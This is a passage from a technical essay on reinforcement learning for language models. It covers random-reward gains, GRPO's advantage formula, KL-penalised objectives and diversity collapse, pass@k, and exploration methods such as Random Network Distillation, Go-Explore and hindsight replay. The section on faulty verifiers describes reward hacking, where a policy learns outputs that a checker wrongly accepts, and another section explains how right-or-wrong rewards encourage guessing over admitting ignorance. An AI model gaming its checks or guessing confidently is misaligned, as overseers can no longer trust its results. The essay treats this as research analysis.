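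The model may also have been recalling answers. *Checking the Checkers*, a 2026 review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing the first 60% of each, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the same work, only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark that the models could not have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with spurious rewards switches Qwen models from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The original experiments also fit this explanation. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than those for correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

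Part of the apparent gain may come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training. Shao and colleagues found Qwen2.5-Math-7B so sensitive to its prompt that even an irrelevant one could raise its accuracy before training.

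Shao and colleagues repeated their experiments on Llama and OLMo models and found that random rewards brought little improvement or made the models worse. However, a later paper, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), reports gains on models outside the Qwen family and argues that clipping has too weak an effect to explain them. It attributes the gains to the strength of the model, since a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers and random rewards therefore reinforce fewer mistakes.

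Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that explanation with two saved versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from soon after, when its developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen text. Both versions trained on the same stored answers with the same random marks, so neither had fewer mistakes to reinforce. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the problems were newly generated arithmetic exercises.

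In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, and marked the answers at random. The best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run rose above 23%. The training contained no maths problems and no correct marks, so it can only have made the model better at using abilities it already had.

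Random rewards sometimes push a capable model towards a better policy, but the best runs overstate how reliably this happens. Choosing the best of 32 runs requires checking their answers, which brings back information that the random rewards had excluded. Across twelve versions of OLMo-2 from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the average gain exceeded 10 points in only three versions. Even in the version with the largest average gain, four of the eight runs produced most of it.

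### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang and colleagues (2025) graded answers correctly but trained the model on only one problem, which it attempted repeatedly. Shao and colleagues report that this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, close to the 29.1-point gain from a full training set.

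The model can learn little more about mathematics from its marks than the answer to that one problem, however many marks it receives. If it already found the answer in one attempt out of 100, the answer provides 6.6 bits of information and is almost useless for solving 500 other problems. The marks can still reinforce general habits that help solve the training problem, such as finishing the calculation and stating the result in the expected form. Most of the gain must come from such habits, which the model had before training.

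Shao and colleagues found that the method consistently improved Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not models from other families. One-example training therefore shows that some models need little new information, but it is much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning needs little in general.

Comparing correct rewards with random ones on the same model gives a rough measure of how much of an improvement depends on the rewards being correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards produced a gain only 7.7 points larger than random rewards did. For OLMo-2 at the end of pretraining, Mao and colleagues found average gains on their arithmetic problems of 79.5 points with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones, so nearly all of the improvement depended on correct rewards. Much earlier in pretraining, the gains were 0.4 and 0.5 points respectively, because the model could not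 yet make use of either kind of reward. *Spurious Rewards* recommends using random rewards as a routine control for this reason.

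## What a policy learns from right-or-wrong rewards

When correct marks do drive an improvement, what the policy learns depends on how the training program turns each 1 or 0 into an advantage. It also depends on which answers get the same mark. Every correct solution earns a 1, while a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn a 0.

### Two possible advantages

If a share p of the answers in a GRPO group pass, the mean mark is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). GRPO's formula then leaves only two possible advantages:

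A(success) = √((1 − p)/p)

A(failure) = −√(p/(1 − p))

When one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives it a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer a weight of −0.38. When seven are right, each gets 0.38 and the one wrong answer gets −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes GRPO as a contrast between right and wrong answers, with weights that adapt to the pass rate. The rarer kind of answer always gets the larger weight per answer, but the total weights for right and wrong answers are equal in size.

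A group whose answers all get the same reward produces no gradient, and such groups are common when success is rare. At a pass rate of 0.01, eight answers all fail with probability 0.99⁸, so about 92% of groups produce no gradient. For the random policy on the ten-switch lock, 99.2% of groups produce none. Prompts with a pass rate of 0.99 have the same problem as those with a pass rate of 0.01, because all eight answers usually succeed. Developers can avoid some of this waste by choosing tasks and attempts more carefully.

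Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the average update for a prompt is the gradient of its pass rate, p, multiplied by a weight. Without the division, the weight is the same for every prompt, so training raises the average pass rate. With the division, and in very large groups, the weight is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the slope of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO raises the average of that function instead. Moving a prompt from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as moving one from 50% to 51%. Moving a prompt from 98% to 99% also counts about four times as much, which is harder to justify.

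The effect is much weaker in small groups, because most groups at extreme pass rates contribute nothing. The last column applies Davis and Recht's formula to groups of eight.

| Pass rate | Groups of eight without a gradient | Weight in very large groups | Weight in groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 10 | 2.6 |

A prompt with a pass rate of 0.01 therefore gets 1.4 times the weight of one with a pass rate of 0.5. The formula for large groups would give it 5 times the weight.

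A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Lambert points out that this gives less weight to groups with only one or two successes, which may be the most valuable ones. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer either version. For a single question, both have the same best policy, and a model flexible enough to answer every question correctly would maximise both. They differ when limited capacity or training time forces a trade-off between questions.

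Some programs score answers −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. Under GRPO this makes no difference, because subtracting the mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 2. A program that only subtracts the mean gets advantages twice as large, which is like doubling the learning rate. The choice matters more if the program does neither, because a failure scored 0 then leaves the policy unchanged, while a failure scored −1 makes that answer less likely, even if the whole group failed.

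### Every correct answer scores the same

Suppose a maths problem has an algebraic solution and a geometric one. A model that always answers correctly earns an average reward of 1 whether it uses algebra, geometry or a mixture. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy. Infinitely many policies achieve the maximum reward, and the reward does not favour any of them over the others.

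Even when two correct solutions earn the same reward, training tends to favour the one that was already more common. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per answer, where a higher score means a higher probability, the average policy gradient changes each score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage. Suppose the policy gives an algebraic solution 40% of the time, a geometric one 10% and a wrong answer 50%. Both solutions have an advantage of 0.5, but the algebraic solution's score rises four times as fast because it comes up four times as often. Its lead in score keeps growing as long as the policy sometimes gives wrong answers.

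The narrowing can continue after the policy stops giving wrong answers. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer to find paths through a network of 100 points. Its paths became less varied throughout training, including after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs. Their analysis uses rewards of 0 and 1 without a baseline, so each correct path becomes more likely whenever it is sampled, and chance differences in sampling accumulate. GRPO would stop this particular drift, because it makes no update when every answer in a group is correct.

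The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Let a(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability under the new policy. Training then maximises

J(q) = E_q[r(y)] − β KL(q ‖ a)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ a), is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over answers drawn from q, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing the reward as β log e^{r(y)/β} puts everything into one average:

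J(q) = −β E_q[ log( q(y) / (a(y) e^{r(y)/β}) ) ]

The denominator a(y) e^{r(y)/β} is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1. Dividing it by its sum Z gives a distribution p_β, and the objective becomes

J(q) = β log Z − β KL(q ‖ p_β)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore p_β itself. For a binary reward, p_β multiplies the base model's probability of each correct answer by e^{1/β}, leaves the wrong answers alone and rescales the total to 1. The odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor, e^{1/β}. If the base model's pass rate is p₀ and the target is μ, then

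1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) − log(p₀/(1 − p₀))

Going from 10% to 90% means raising the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.4, so β must be 1/4.4, or about 0.23. A base model that starts at 50% needs a β twice as large to reach 90%. With a β of 0.23, the random policy on the lock would reach a pass rate of only 7%. Dymetman therefore recommends thinking in terms of the target accuracy, since the same β gives very different results with different base models.

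GRPO's division changes these numbers by stretching the gap between a right and a wrong mark from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 3.3 at a pass rate of 10%. In the first round, a β of 0.76 therefore acts like a β of 0.23 on plain marks. The stretch changes with the pass rate. Mroueh analysed the resulting sequence of rounds, assuming that each round finds its best policy exactly, and found that under mild conditions the pass rate settles above the base model's.

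### Why a limited model may collapse

As β approaches zero, the wrong answers disappear from p_β, but the correct ones keep their relative proportions. In Dymetman's example, the base model gives five possible answers probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. If only the first three are correct, their probabilities approach 20%, 44% and 36%. The limit is the base model conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Of all policies that are always right, it has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. That divergence is −log p₀, the surprisal of a single success, where p₀ is the base model's pass rate. For a pass rate of 10%, it is 3.3 bits.

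In theory, a weak penalty preserves the variety of correct answers, but in practice the network may be unable to represent the filtered model. It generates one token at a time, so it must coordinate many choices to spread probability over all correct answers in the right proportions, which is much harder than repeating one memorised answer.

Dymetman compares two imperfect policies in the five-answer example. One is right 93% of the time and divides its correct answers in the filtered model's proportions. The other is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. The second policy has a much larger KL divergence from the base model, but when β is below about 0.06, the penalty for this is small enough that its extra five percentage points of accuracy give it the higher score.

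He also trained a tiny model in which this conflict is unavoidable. The model generates three symbols from an alphabet of three, and an answer is correct if the first symbol equals the last. But each choice depends only on the previous symbol, so the model can't use the first symbol when choosing the last. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three answers that repeat one symbol throughout, whereas the filtered model would have put about half of its probability on the other six correct answers. At β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% on just one of those three.

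Another policy of the same limited kind came much closer to the filtered model by one standard measure, but it was right only about 39% of the time. The experiment therefore shows a trade-off between accuracy and variety, in which a small β favours accuracy. Dymetman makes a qualitative prediction that real language models will collapse, but does not prove it. Even a model that can represent the filtered model may collapse, because the steep early gain in accuracy can lead training towards a single answer. Starting from a policy trained with a stronger penalty reduced this problem.

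### Whether training narrows what a model can solve

If training concentrates on a few answers, the model may lose its only way of solving some hard problems. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a problem with pass rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time. Training raises the first pass rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

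Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. The base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

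Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. The base model solved nearly all of the 2024 AIME problems that the trained model solved. It also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, although this check covered only two problems. Raising the randomness of the trained model's sampling to match the base model's closed only part of the gap between the two models. A model that had instead learned from a stronger model's written solutions did better than its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

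Yue and colleagues also tried a KL penalty with a β of 0.001, which gave a similar pass@1 but a much lower pass@128 than using no penalty. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat. However, a β of 0.001 is so small that it places practically no limit on accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about a penalty strong enough to hold the policy near the base model. It also doesn't explain why such a weak penalty did worse than none.

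Blind search can also produce a high pass@k. An agent that sets the lock's switches by tossing coins has a pass@1,024 of 63%. An agent that has learned nine of the ten switches is more capable, but its advantage shrinks to 37 points at that k. Yue and colleagues reduced the problem of lucky guesses by reading some of the reasoning and by including programming tasks, where a lucky guess rarely passes every test.

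In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept the falling scores but dispute the conclusion. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through a set of competition problems. On two hard benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Much of the loss in pass@256 therefore came after pass@1 had almost stopped improving.

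Their explanation starts from how quickly pass@256 reaches its ceiling. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated pass rate is 1/8, and 256 attempts at that rate would almost certainly include a success. Further updates on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but they can still narrow the policy. However, one success is weaker evidence than this explanation assumes, because a problem with a true pass rate of 0.001 will occasionally produce a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 23%.

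An intervention by Chen and colleagues gives stronger support. When they updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Updating on problems with more successes caused progressively larger declines. Their rewards were −1 and +1, so a group of eight failures could still push the policy away from its wrong answers. GRPO would have made no update from such a group.

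Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in ordinary training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. This evidence is weaker because a problem the model solves 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. The model could then solve it in the next 256 attempts without having changed.

Later work tries to establish when the loss occurs. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to prompts that the base model rarely solves, arguing that training can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one has appeared in any sample. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives a condition under which the curves must cross. The base model must overtake the trained model if training lowers the pass rates of enough very hard prompts, but otherwise it need not. This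 would reconcile Yue and colleagues' results with ProRL, a study in which longer training kept the trained model ahead.

Improving old skills can also be hard to distinguish from acquiring new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) notes that the chance of completing a chain of steps shrinks exponentially with its length, so small improvements in each step can let a policy solve problems it almost never solved before. If an agent sets each switch correctly with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, its chance of opening the lock rises from 0.1% to 35%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the view that training improves old skills rather than adding new ones, at least for arithmetic. It attributes the gains to changes in the model's output distribution, not to changes in how the model internally represents its errors.

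The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that the outcome depends on the base model. In this view, training mainly sharpens what the model already does well, but may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its ability. That fits the evidence better than a general rule that training does or does not produce new behaviour. Yue and colleagues measured a real narrowing, but Chen and colleagues' intervention shows that the choice of updates can reverse it.

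### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else also encourages guessing. If a model has probability c of being right, answering earns c on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so any guess with some chance of success does better. Kalai and colleagues make this argument mainly about benchmark scoring in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), but the arithmetic is the same for a training reward.

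A penalty for wrong answers restores the incentive to abstain. If a wrong answer earns −w, answering earns c − w(1 − c) on average, which is positive only when c is greater than w/(1 + w). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t, the penalty must be

w = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, and 9 for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question to specify how much certainty the situation requires.

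When a right answer earns +1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn −1, abstaining earns no more than answering wrongly. Abstaining needs a reward between the other two, though it doesn't have to be 0. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Rewards of 1, 0 and −3 give the same threshold. GRPO computes identical advantages from both sets because they differ only by a shift and a scale.

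The penalty for wrong answers can interfere with learning from sparse rewards. With a penalty of 1, a random attempt at the lock earns about −1 on average, while abstaining earns 0. In a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, GRPO gives the abstention an advantage of 2.65, so the policy may learn to stop trying before it has ever succeeded. On tasks like this, a penalty makes more sense once the policy has begun to succeed.

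Damani and colleagues took a different approach in their 2025 paper *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their model gives an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward combines correctness with a calibration score:

R = z − (q − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence earns −0.81, while the same answer given with 10% confidence earns −0.01. If the answer is right with probability c, the average reward is

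c − c(1 − q)² − (1 − c)q²

The derivative of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence q is 2(c − q), so the reward is highest when q equals c, the model's true chance of being right. The expected reward is then c², which still increases with accuracy. Without the first term, which rewards correctness, a model could get the maximum calibration score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence.

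Damani and colleagues report that this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, whereas ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse. Because the reward also depends on confidence, GRPO still produces an update when eight answers are all wrong but differ in confidence. That update trains the model to express less confidence, but does not show it a better answer.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

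So far, a mark of 1 has always meant a correct answer. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability f and rejects a right one with probability m, whatever else the answer contains. The share of answers that it accepts is then

f + (1 − m − f) p

Only the last term depends on the policy, so the gradient of the average mark is the true gradient multiplied by 1 − m − f. If the error rates m and f are both 10%, the gradient keeps its direction but shrinks to 80% of its size. If they add up to 1, the marks carry no information, as with the coin-toss rewards that nevertheless raised some models' scores. If they add up to more than 1, training makes the policy worse.

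When successes are rare, false acceptances soon outnumber them and, under GRPO, also weaken the update. At a true pass rate of 0.01, with false acceptance and false rejection rates both at 10%, the false acceptances triple the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. In large groups, this shrinks the average update to about a quarter of its error-free size. False rejections alone would shrink it by only 5%.

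If a grader marks right answers wrong at a known rate m and wrong answers right at a known rate f, subtracting f from the average mark and dividing by 1 − m − f corrects for these errors. The correction has no effect under GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. More samples can average out random errors, but not errors that depend on the content of the answer.

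Suppose the lock's sensor also reports success whenever the first three switches point left, although the true combination starts with a switch to the right. The sensor then accepts 128 wrong combinations out of 1,024, as well as the right one, so its false-acceptance rate for a random policy is 12.5%. The policy soon learns to set the first three switches to the left. Every episode then earns 1, the lock never opens, and the false-acceptance rate is 100%. If the sensor had instead accepted a random 12.5% of wrong attempts, the right combination would still have earned the highest average reward.

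A verifier's error rate measured before training can be badly misleading afterwards, because the policy learns to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking. Mroueh cites a 2024 study in which Lambert and colleagues observed it even with simple programmed checks, such as whether an answer followed formatting instructions, when the KL penalty was weak.

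Checking only the final answer has a similar weakness, because faulty reasoning can lead to the right result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind accepted answers to very hard problems (pass rates above zero but below 5%) and counted how many of the solved problems had at least one accepted answer with valid reasoning.

| Problems | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
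| 2024 AIME, after excluding one ambiguous case for the base model | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

These are counts of problems, and a problem counts as valid even if only one of its accepted answers had sound reasoning and the rest were right by luck. The counts therefore set no upper limit on the share of accepted answers with faulty reasoning.

Training can still improve the reasoning if sound reasoning leads to accepted answers more often than faulty reasoning does. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a version of this for GRPO, in which the average advantage of sound reasoning is proportional to the difference between the two acceptance rates. This difference corresponds to the factor 1 − m − f if we treat the final-answer check as an imperfect verifier of reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to an accepted answer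 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 30%, the factor is 0.6. On questions with two options, faulty reasoning succeeds about half the time, so the factor falls to about 0.4.

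## Finding a first success when rewards are rare

A policy gradient can only reinforce a success that has already happened. On a lock with n switches, a random policy needs 2ⁿ episodes on average to produce its first success. A simulator that runs a thousand episodes per second would need about 17 minutes for twenty switches and 35 years for forty.

Robot tasks can be just as hard. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, ran a random policy for 600,000 episodes on each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, such as putting a lid on a box. It never succeeded, so its chance of success per episode is very probably below 1 in 200,000 on each task.

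Researchers help the agent reach a first success sooner by rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states, treating whatever state it reached as the goal, or starting it closer to the goal. Each method uses some knowledge about the task in place of the missing reward. Novelty bonuses and relabelled goals do not reveal the code of the ten-switch lock. Starting with some switches already set correctly makes the code easy to learn, but whoever sets them must already know the code.

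### Rewarding novelty

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The training program adds the bonus i to the task's own reward e, so the agent learns from r = e + i. If the program can count how often the agent has visited a state s, it can compute the bonus from that count, N(s):

i(s) = 1/√N(s)

A state is worth 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. Some researchers use 1/N(s), which falls faster.

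A bonus can help if the lock is replaced with ten doors in a row, each with one switch. The right setting lets the agent into the next room, and the wrong one ends the episode. The only reward is still a 1 for passing the tenth door, so a random policy still succeeds once in 1,024 episodes on average. But each right choice now earns a bonus because it takes the agent to a room it has rarely seen, so the agent can learn one door at a time. A learner that remembered every result would need only six episodes on average. It would need the same number on the lock if it learned the position of the first wrong switch after each failure.

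On the original lock, a right setting looks no different from a wrong one. All 1,024 combinations are equally new until the agent tries them, so a novelty bonus can at best stop it from repeating failures, which only about halves the average number of tries. Novelty bonuses rely on unfamiliar states leading towards the reward, and they work best when there are far fewer states than sequences of actions. The row of doors has only eleven rooms, while the lock has 1,024 final states.

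Simple counting breaks down in video games, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, measured novelty with two neural networks instead. The target network f has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers. The predictor network f̂ learns to reproduce those numbers for the observations the agent has collected. The bonus is the predictor's squared error:

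i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The target's outputs have no meaning of their own, but the predictor's error is useful because a network usually predicts well on observations like those it has trained on and badly on others. If the predictor learned to copy the target everywhere, the bonus would vanish for new states too. To check for this, Burda and colleagues trained a predictor on images of handwritten zeros mixed with varying numbers of images of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

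Some earlier methods gave the agent a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation from the current one and its action. This goes wrong when the outcome is random. An agent watching static on a television can never predict the next picture, so it can collect the bonus forever without moving. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

Burda and colleagues saw a version of it in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player searches a maze of rooms for keys and treasure. In their setup, the game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the agent could not predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary between two rooms. It was rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation, so it ended up moving back and forth between the rooms.

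Random Network Distillation removes this source of error because the target's output depends only on the current observation. But it does not guarantee that the agent will ignore static. Each picture of static is a new observation, so the bonus fades only if the predictor generalises from one picture to the next.

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has 24 rooms, and even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Agents trained only on the bonus consistently found more than half of the rooms. When the game's score was also used as a reward, the best agent often found 22.

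Burda and colleagues let the expected bonus carry over from one game to the next, so that a dangerous jump towards a new room could still be worth trying. They did not let the expected score carry over, because an agent could then collect an early reward, lose on purpose and start again.

The bonus was less useful for long-term plans. To finish the level, the player must save two of its four keys for the last two doors, even though opening easier doors earns points immediately. The agent rarely discovered this strategy. Once it had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often spent its time jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Bonuses tied to progress can prevent such distractions under certain conditions.

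### Returning to a state before exploring from it

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) identify two other reasons why exploration fails. An agent may lose track of a promising place, for instance because the bonus along the way has worn off. It may also fail to return because exploratory actions throw it off course. If a route requires 100 exact actions and the agent gets each one wrong 5% of the time, it completes the route in 0.6% of attempts.

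Their method, which first appeared in *Go-Explore* (2019), keeps an archive of the states the agent has reached. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking each game screen until screens that look alike become identical. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones.
2. Return to it by restoring a saved state of the simulator.
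3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, and replace the stored route to a known cell if the new one is shorter or scores higher.

The result is a list of actions that may work only if the game unfolds in exactly the same way. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore used the best routes as demonstrations to train a policy that could cope with random disturbances.

The table gives average scores in Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues report the scores up to 8,152, and Ecoffet and colleagues the higher ones.

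| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Agent with a bonus for errors in predicting the next observation | 400 |
| Agent without a bonus | 2,497 |
| Average human | 4,753 |
| Random Network Distillation | 8,152 |
| Go-Explore, with cells based on shrunken screens | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore, with hand-chosen cells and no saved states | 97,728 |
| Go-Explore, with hand-chosen cells and saved states | 1,731,645 |

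The hand-chosen cells recorded the agent's room, position, level and keys. With saved states, this knowledge raised the score about fortyfold, to above the human record of 1.2 million. When the program could not restore saved states, it trained a policy to travel back to the chosen cell. This was slower than restoring a state but still far better than earlier methods.

Go-Explore also solved a simulated robot task that gave a reward only when the arm put an object on a particular shelf. A standard policy gradient method found no reward in a billion frames. Neither did an agent with a count-based bonus, even though it used the same cells as Go-Explore and 50 times as many frames. The cells recorded whether the gripper was touching or holding the object, so the designers had already specified which changes mattered. Nobody could write such a description for the ten-switch lock without knowing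 the code. Go-Explore could return to any partly set lock, but it would have no basis for favoring one with the right settings.

### Treating the state reached as the goal

A failed episode shows how to reach the state it ended in. With hindsight experience replay, the training program stores the episode a second time as though that state had been the goal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with a puzzle in which the agent sees a row of n bits and a target row, and each action flips one bit. The reward is −1 after every step until the two rows match.

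Suppose the row starts at 0000 and the target is 1101. One failed episode might go as follows:

| Action | Row afterwards | Reward with target 1101 | Reward with target 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 3 | 0010 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 4 | 0011 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 3 | 0001 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 0101 | −1 | 0 |

With the original target, all four rewards are the same, so the agent learns almost nothing. When the program changes the target to 0101, the last action becomes a success, and the agent learns to flip bit 2 when only that bit differs from the target. A network that takes the target as an input can generalize this to other bits and targets.

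The new rewards are valid because the target affects which actions the agent chooses, but not what those actions do. The learning method must still be off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions the current policy would not have chosen. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a deep Q-network, which estimates the return of each action. The network alone solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits, but with hindsight replay it solved the 50-bit version, which has about 10¹⁵ possible settings. The agent could have visited only a tiny fraction of them, so it must have learned a general rule.

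The ten-switch lock resembles the bit puzzle, except that the agent cannot see the target combination. If the program relabels a failed combination as the goal, the agent learns how to set the switches to a combination it is given, but this does not help it open the lock when nobody can tell it the right one.

Hindsight replay requires that the program can replace the original goal with one that the final state satisfies and recompute the rewards for it. Learning about the new goal must also help the agent reach the original one. Moving an object to a target position meets these conditions, since wherever the object ends up could have been the target. Proving theorems usually does not, because a failed attempt to prove one theorem seldom proves another.

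Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target. The agent solved all three tasks almost perfectly with hindsight replay but learned none of them without it. Using a count-based bonus instead led to only some progress on sliding. The most useful substitute goals were states the agent reached later in the same episode. Adding four or eight of them for each stored step worked best, while adding more left too little experience with the original goals.

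Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar trade-off when they added the method to AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with search. Too few relabelled samples left the reward sparse, and too many made learning unstable. Hindsight replay can also fail when the space of goals is very large. *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that hindsight replay still worked on 50 bits, but that in a task of moving a point to a target, it did much worse as the number of dimensions grew. In such a space, the states an agent reaches by chance may be of little use for learning how to reach a distant goal.

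### Reaching a goal without any reward

Later work trains agents to reach a goal without any reward. Liu and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks. One turns the current state s and action a into a vector φ(s, a), and the other turns a possible future state g into a vector ψ(g). The product φ(s, a)·ψ(g) should be high for states that the agent reached after s and a in the same episode, and low for states from other episodes. Every episode supplies training examples, whether or not it succeeds. The policy chooses actions that give a high product for the goal.

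Liu and colleagues gave the agent one observation of the desired final state and had it aim for that state in every episode. On the three robot tasks that the random policy never solved, the first success came after about 3,200, 9,300 and 15,900 episodes on average. The agent first learned to move its hand, then to push the object, then to pick it up. This agent did better than one that practised on a range of easy and hard goals chosen by people.

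Liu and colleagues could not explain why this worked. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the policy is in effect rewarded for reaching states whose vectors resemble the goal's. At first, nearly all states have such vectors. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes their vectors less like the goal's, so the policy moves on to states it has not tried. Once the agent reaches the goal, the policy becomes more likely to visit the states along the successful route.

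To test this explanation, they gave part of a maze the same vector as the goal. The agent was strongly drawn to that area and often detoured through it even when it later reached the real goal.

This process resembles R-MAX, an older method that assumes every unvisited state offers the maximum reward. In the worst case, the agent would have to search every state, and Bastankhah and colleagues do not prove a limit on how many episodes it needs. The ten-switch lock would be close to this worst case, because even if the agent saw a picture of the open lock, one failed combination would not help it work out which of the others was right.

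Contrastive training also gives a network far more to learn from than one success-or-failure reward per episode, which may allow the network to be much larger. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, deepened the networks from 4 layers to 64 and counted how many of 1,000 steps the agent spent near its goal. The count rose two- to fivefold in robot-arm tasks, more than twentyfold in some long mazes and more than fiftyfold in tasks with a simulated human body. The largest ratios are partly due to the small networks' poor performance. The simulated human fell over or threw itself towards the goal with 4 layers, but walked there with 16. In one maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers.

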